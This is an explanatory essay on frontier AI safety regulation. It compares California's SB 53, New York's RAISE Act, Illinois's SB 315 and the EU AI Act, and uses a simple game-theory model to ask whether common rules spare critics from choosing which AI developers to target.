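# Industry-wide regulation as a way out of choosing which AI developers to criticize

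## Why critics of AI developers must choose whom to criticize

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people object to how they do this, and some, including researchers, campaigners and bloggers, worry most about severe harm. They fear that an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale, or that its makers could lose control of it. These critics cannot press every company at once, so they must choose which to press, and they disagree about the choice, sometimes bitterly.

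### The developers and their models

Five of the main developers are American or have American owners: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) refers to xAI as SpaceXAI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades all nine companies on the scale American schools use. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators, including testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

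| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
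| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

A careful developer is one that outside assessments rate as safer than its rivals, or one that changes its conduct when people criticize it. A laggard's safety practice falls clearly below that of its rivals. Both labels are comparative. In one assessment by seven reviewers, Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. The grades depend partly on judgment, since the reviewers chose their own weights, and one reviewer runs a group that advocates AI regulation. Still, it is hard to attribute the gap between scores of 2.66 and 0.33 to the reviewers' preferences.

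These companies compete to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, translate and answer questions. "At or near the highest level" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers who want to regulate such models need a number. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a good AI chip of recent years, would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. Ten thousand such chips working together would take a little under four months. Training compute is a crude guide to danger because it measures the effort that went into a model and is only a weak indicator of what the model can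 do. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Several of the developers have also published a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other four companies in the table were not among them, and in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging each of the four to publish a full framework.

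In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training real help in creating a known biological threat. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before releasing it. OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, past which it requires safeguards even during development. Some frameworks provide for a halt if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

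The companies write their own frameworks and can change them. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Critics who only count broken promises will be harder on companies with detailed frameworks than on a company like Mistral, which has no full framework and so has made far fewer public promises that it could break.

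### Why critics cannot treat every company alike

Critics would struggle to criticize every company as much as it deserves, because a pressure campaign takes staff, money and months of persistence, and a dozen half-hearted campaigns may achieve less than one serious one. Tyler Johnston, who came to AI from animal advocacy, explained in a forum comment why his campaign had targeted Cognition, a fairly small company that makes AI programming tools. He thought the resources needed to win grow roughly with the size of the target, and his group wanted to build up supporters and a reputation before it took on the largest companies. Cognition made risky systems, lagged well behind on safety, and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this." This is a sensible way to choose a first target, but it helps less with the laggards in the table, since Alibaba and xAI are not small.

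Critics also have limited credibility. A critic who uses the same words about a company graded C+ and a company graded F tells the public nothing about the difference and gives neither company a reason to improve. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus deliberately praises Anthropic for particular good acts, partly so that its employees will take the criticism seriously, and partly to be more discerning than a critic who always says "Anthropic bad". But Brangus complains that readers take approval of one decision for approval of the whole company, and that Anthropic's employees sometimes cite the praise as evidence of how good their employer is.

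Critics also risk losing access to models. Much safety research requires working with the most capable models, and the companies decide who can use them, sometimes before release. An organization that hopes to test next year's model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that will train it. Brangus reports that many people in AI safety deliberately criticize the leading companies less for this reason, and that many of them have said so in private. This is one blogger's account of unnamed acquaintances, but the incentive is clear without it. The more access a company gives to outsiders, the more of them have something to lose by criticizing it, so a researcher's silence about Anthropic is poor evidence of approval.

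### Careful developers or laggards

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's. Trazzi's statement, which appears in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, contained one specific request, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, say publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Both men chose companies that now rank in the top three of the index, and no one went on hunger strike outside DeepSeek.

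Critics have a reason to choose a careful developer, which is likely to employ people who already worry about the risks and who may listen and make the argument internally. Trazzi's retrospective, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, reports support from Google DeepMind employees. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought that strike was a waste because it could not force Anthropic to do anything, Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting the problem, and nearly all the attention would come from people who were already sympathetic. Later events don't show which of them was right. By mid-2026 Hassabis had said he would support a pause if rivals stopped too, a condition attached to every such call from the industry, and this is close to what Trazzi had asked for. But Anthropic and OpenAI also came out for conditional pauses, within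 days of each other, so it would be rash to credit a hunger strike.

Suppose that criticism damages a careful developer's reputation without changing its conduct. Some customers and prospective engineers will go to other companies instead. If those companies have lower grades, the critics have moved money and talent from a safer developer to more dangerous ones. The people who argue about this effect offer little evidence of its size, but it is the main reason some of them want to limit criticism of Anthropic.

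In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, Westover describes a change of mind about singling out Anthropic for criticism. Westover thinks people who can't be dissuaded from making AI more capable should do it at Anthropic, or failing that at Google DeepMind, because both have safety teams and a better safety culture than other developers. Westover also used to fault Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for building AI while putting the chance that it causes human extinction at around 25 percent, as Westover remembers the figure. But an executive who builds the same technology and denies the danger can't be accused of that inconsistency. If critics direct their anger only at the one who admits the risk, they give every executive a reason to stop admitting it. Westover also thinks people often reach true beliefs before they act on them.

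Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, opposes sparing Anthropic. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argues that one company with a good reputation shields all the others. Many people feel unable to oppose an industry unless all of it is bad, she writes, so a supposed "good guy" makes regulation harder to win. She adds that if campaigners spared Anthropic and brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they would only have won the race for Anthropic. Liron Shapira also interviewed her, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, about whether to shame individual employees as well as their companies.

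Much of her case depends on the premise that nobody should try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without a scientific consensus that it is safe and the consent of the public. The difference between a C+ and an F hardly matters to people who accept that premise, but it matters a great deal to those who expect some company to build superintelligence regardless and care which one does. Critics can also refuse leniency on narrower grounds. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues that the stakes are too high and the incentives too bad for indulgent readings of what the companies publish about their own models, and it deliberately uses best-case examples to show this.

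The laggards deserve more criticism than they get from either camp. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure there linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision. They also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks and sometimes dismiss them. But a company can ignore criticism it deserves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, which are also the bottom four in the table. Two of them, xAI and DeepSeek, fell from a D to an F in about seven months, so they evidently did not improve in response to their earlier bad grades.

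That evidence is weaker than it looks. A company can answer a questionnaire without heeding its critics, and because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, a company that doesn't respond automatically gets a slightly lower grade. Meta is also an exception to the pattern. It had a D in December 2025, answered the survey, and rose from sixth place to fourth. Criticism may have had little to do with this, because Meta was one of five companies, including xAI, that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The careful developers retreated from their promises to pause even though they had plenty of critics at the time.

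The companies that retreated often pointed to their competitors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, has some sympathy for the people inside them. He told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that they feel trapped in a race. If one company stops, he said, its competitors will outcompete it, so in the end only "binding safety standards on everyone" can work.

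Some people who want AI developed more safely think they could avoid choosing which developers to criticize by campaigning for rules that bind every developer, such as California's SB 53 or the European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models. Critics would no longer have to choose if the rules held careful developers and laggards to the same standard.

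## What the American state laws and the EU rules require

Four laws bind the developers of frontier models or soon will: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, SB 315 in Illinois, and the chapter on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Laws like these can make a company disclose what it does, keep promises it wrote itself, or meet a standard that somebody else set. The difference matters most for laggards, because a laggard can obey a disclosure rule by publishing an accurate account of poor safety work, and it can easily keep its promises if it promises little. Only an outside standard obliges it to work more like a careful developer. The American state laws almost entirely require disclosure and promise-keeping, and only the AI Act sets an outside standard for the safety of the models themselves.

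### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if it carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to undergo a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he asked a group of academics for advice.

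The group's report led to SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they regulate AI early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence needed to decide what later laws should contain. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable defense of a law without an outside standard, but only as a first step, and Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last one.

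### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards applied in response, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as its getting around human oversight. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which leaves the content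 almost entirely up to it. For example, the framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides on a release, but it would apparently comply even if it let executives review an assessment and release the model anyway.

The framework only has to cover "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot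 that harms many users one at a time.

Companies can also change their frameworks. A large frontier developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must then follow the new version. SB 53 would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as four leading developers had fully or partly done by mid-2026, provided that it published its justification on time. The company would violate the law if it left the promise in its published framework but didn't keep it.

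A developer of any revenue must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, though it does not need anyone's approval to release the model. A smaller developer's report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. Many companies already publish similar information in a "system card", the technical report that accompanies a new model, and SB 53 lets them use it in place of a separate report.

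Companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can, so SB 53 also covers internal use. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are confidential.

The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, and developers must report them to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names.

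SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large frontier developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's careless claim could put the company in breach even if it was sincere.

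The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop such an employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and may not punish the employee for doing so. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. These rules don't cover an engineer who doesn't work on these risks, though California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation.

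The enacted text of California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, although some summaries give the maximum as $10 million. The penalty applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no such penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for it, although employees can sue over retaliation. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can owe the penalty, so $1 million is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit would also embarrass the company, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a major model.

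### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it contained an outside standard, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. She complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to SB 53 and removed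 the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, so governors in two states have now rejected or removed such a standard. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53's duties and tightens several. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days, counted from when they determine that it happened or have enough facts to reasonably believe it did. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the regulator's agreement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower section.

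New York also gives the job to a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and large frontier developers pay for it. Each developer must file a statement with the office every two years giving its business names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement can owe $1,000 a day. Nothing in the act makes the statement depend on how safe the company's models are, so the requirement is only a little like a license. The office's power to write rules may matter more. The office can consider new reporting and publication requirements without waiting for the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to lawmakers. The examples in New York's act all concern information, so they give the office little basis for setting safety standards for models.

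Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law, and whistleblower rules much like California's. Starting January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file an ownership statement and renew it every year. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on January 1, 2028. The sections on incident reports and whistleblowers have no start date of their own, but Illinois laws passed in the spring normally take effect the following January 1, which would be in 2027.

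The main addition is a yearly independent audit, also required from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state had required one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes.

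The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These rules give the duty to follow a framework much more force, because an outsider will check every year for broken promises. But the audit covers compliance with the law, which doesn't require a framework to be any good, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass.

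### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many uses of AI and has one chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its requirements took effect on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2, 2027, to make older models comply.

Under Article 53, the provider of any general-purpose model has four main duties. It must document how it trained and tested the model and give that documentation to the authorities on request. It must give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their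 model poses "systemic risk".

A model with systemic risk is roughly one of the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures or misuse could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

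The EU rules require providers to reduce risk, and the Commission can decide that a provider has not done enough. The state laws have no real counterpart to this duty. California requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to mitigation and then do what it described.

Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" are open to argument. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes them more definite. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the act, while those that don't have the same legal duties and must convince the Commission by other means.

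Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and assesses at least four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and commits not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It sends the Commission a report on the model by the time of release. The deadlines for first reports of serious incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, with ten days for a death. Like SB 53, the Code relies on companies' own promises, since signatories choose their own level of acceptable risk, but under the Code those promises have to satisfy a regulator.

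For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under this chapter. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules in full. It can demand documents from a company, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can require the company to comply with its duties and, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the company withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

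### The four laws compared

The table shows the duties of the largest developers. The EU column covers models with systemic risk.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Ownership statement January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to disclose | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | As in California, plus ownership statement | As in New York, plus audit report | Technical documentation, training-content summary, incidents |
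| Duty to keep own promises | Follow own framework | Follow own framework | Follow own framework, with a yearly outside audit | Only through the voluntary Code of Practice |
| Outside standard for model safety | None | None | None | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, secure the model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
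| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this act | Yes | Through a separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws contain some rules that companies can't write for themselves, such as the ban on false statements and the protection of whistleblowers. These rules concern honesty and the treatment of employees. A company could obey all of them and still release a model that most experts considered too dangerous, unless it had promised not to.

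### Whether federal law will override the state laws

The three state laws may not last. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and federal agencies can sometimes do so by regulation, within the powers Congress has given them. A president has no general power to cancel state laws by order.

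In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws counted as "onerous". MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* adds that the administration directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Such pressure is less likely to work in California, New York and Illinois, where Democratic governors signed the frontier AI laws.

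The clearest effect so far has been in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably weren't the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had been arguing over the original act since they passed it. Still, the change suggests that a state under legal pressure may weaken its own law without losing in court.

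In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the agency had that authority, its theory would be a poor fit for the frontier AI laws, because the proposal concerns the accuracy of what AI systems tell people, while those laws mostly regulate what companies publish and report about catastrophic risk.

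A federal statute would be a much bigger threat to the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft combined federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification with a three-year limit on state regulation. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

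On July 23 the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from that draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement, similar to Illinois's, would apply nationwide. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

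The bill's preemption clause would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If courts take "new" to mean obligations created after the federal act passes, the three laws would survive but the states could not strengthen them. If courts take it to mean anything beyond the federal requirements, the states could lose the stricter parts of the laws they already have.

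Trahan has since moved toward protecting the states. In an explanation of the bill published on November 19, she called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast notes that this leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits.

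No federal statute had displaced the three laws by the end of November 2026, so unless a court intervenes, SB 53 should remain in force and the RAISE Act should take effect on schedule. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. That House may well prefer a federal minimum. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. In March, his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

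## The argument that common rules remove the choice

Laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act could free critics from choosing which developers to criticize, but only if a good deal else is true. In its best form, the argument from common rules has five premises:

1. The rules cover every developer that matters.
2. The rules constrain those developers comparably.
3. Developers obey the rules without selective public pressure.
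4. Campaigners can win the rules without selective criticism.
5. No developer bends the rules to its own benefit.

So a person who wants AI developed more safely can campaign for the rules and need not choose which developers to criticize.

"Selective" means aimed at some developers and not others. A campaigner who reports every violation by every company isn't selective, even if one company commits most of them. Rules "constrain" developers, in the sense meant here, only if they limit the conduct that critics object to. A law that required every developer to publish its postal address wouldn't qualify, because it would bind them all equally without making any of them safer.

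The argument needs all five premises because, if any one of them fails, critics can again have to choose between developers. They have to decide what to do about any developer that the rules miss or barely restrain. If companies comply only when they are publicly embarrassed, someone has to decide which ones to embarrass. If legislators act only after hearing about particular companies' failures, campaigners have to pick the examples. And if one developer helps to write rules that put its rivals at a disadvantage, supporting the rules means taking its side.

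### Who has argued something like this

The five-premise argument is a reconstruction. Most people who come close to it argue only that a common rule protects careful developers from being undercut. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, presents SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". Anthropic (2025) used the same phrase when it endorsed the bill that September, and warned that without the law, developers might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It also conceded that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, which raises doubt about whether the rules cover everyone.

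In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher applies the point to Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready, a promise the company dropped in February 2026. Gallagher thinks the requirements were sound and failed "because they applied to Anthropic alone". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had similarly told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But Gallagher argues for common standards by describing the failures of four named companies, so at least one supporter of common rules sees no reason to stop naming companies.

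Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* objects that competition can push companies toward safety without ensuring that they all act safely. Meta, for instance, published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The post therefore also calls for "lifting up the floor". In a February 2026 statement for the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark said more bluntly that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

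By the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The heads of the leading companies also made proposals, including one from Sam Altman of OpenAI for an American-led international body to certify companies and safety standards. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), critics feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to serve themselves rather than the public.

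None of these people concludes that critics can stop choosing which developers to criticize. That conclusion is more common in online discussion, where people sometimes say that it is futile to demand that one business do the right thing and lose to its competitors, and that activists should press the government instead.

### Two developers in a race

Ice hockey players had the same problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when most of them skated without helmets although they knew the danger. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules* quotes a player who told Newsweek in 1969 that he went without one "because the other guys don't". The economist Thomas Schelling explained why such players might still vote to make helmets compulsory. As a column in the Taipei Times (2005) retells his argument, a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which improves his team's odds of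 winning, but he is also more likely to be injured. If everyone plays without a helmet, no team gains an advantage and every player faces the higher risk of injury.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast. The invented numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
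| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast is worth 1 more to A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Game theorists say that going fast "dominates". Both developers therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

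With these numbers, trust can't solve the problem, because A does better by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use a general version of this table to examine when AI companies would cooperate on safety, and they list confidence in the other company as one thing that helps.

Now suppose that A cares about criticism and B doesn't. A campaign lowers A's payoff from going fast by 1.5, to 2.5 if B is careful and 0.5 if B is fast. Being careful would give A 3 or 1, so A becomes careful. The campaign doesn't penalize B, so B still goes fast. The critics have made A careful, but A's payoff has fallen from 2 to 1 and B's has risen from 2 to 4.

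Whether the public is better off depends on where the danger comes from, which the table doesn't show. If each fast developer adds its own risk, for example by releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon, then one fast developer is better than two. But if most of the danger comes from whoever is ahead, the critics have made things worse by helping B take the lead.

Suppose a law makes each developer expect a penalty of 1.5 for going fast. A developer that goes fast alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both go fast, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by being careful while the other went fast. So both are careful and get 3, and neither pays the penalty. Without the law each would have got 2, so a developer can sincerely ask for a law that threatens it with fines. This also partly answers the complaint that the industry could stop by itself,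 since a developer that stopped alone would get only 1.

### How large the penalty must be

A regulator won't catch every violation, so the expected penalty is the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *F*. Against a careful rival, going fast brings 4 − *pF* and being careful brings 3. Against a fast rival, going fast brings 2 − *pF* and being careful brings 1. Both comparisons give the same condition for being careful to pay at least as well:

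*p* × *F* ≥ 1

At exactly 1 the developer is indifferent, so in practice the expected penalty should be somewhat higher. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must be at least 2, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must be at least 10. The 1 on the right-hand side is what a developer gains by going fast. For a real company, that would be the money, market share and prestige gained by releasing a model earlier or with less testing, and nobody outside the company knows that figure very well. *To regulate or not* (2019) applies the same idea to a longer race, in which an unsafe player may be caught at each step.

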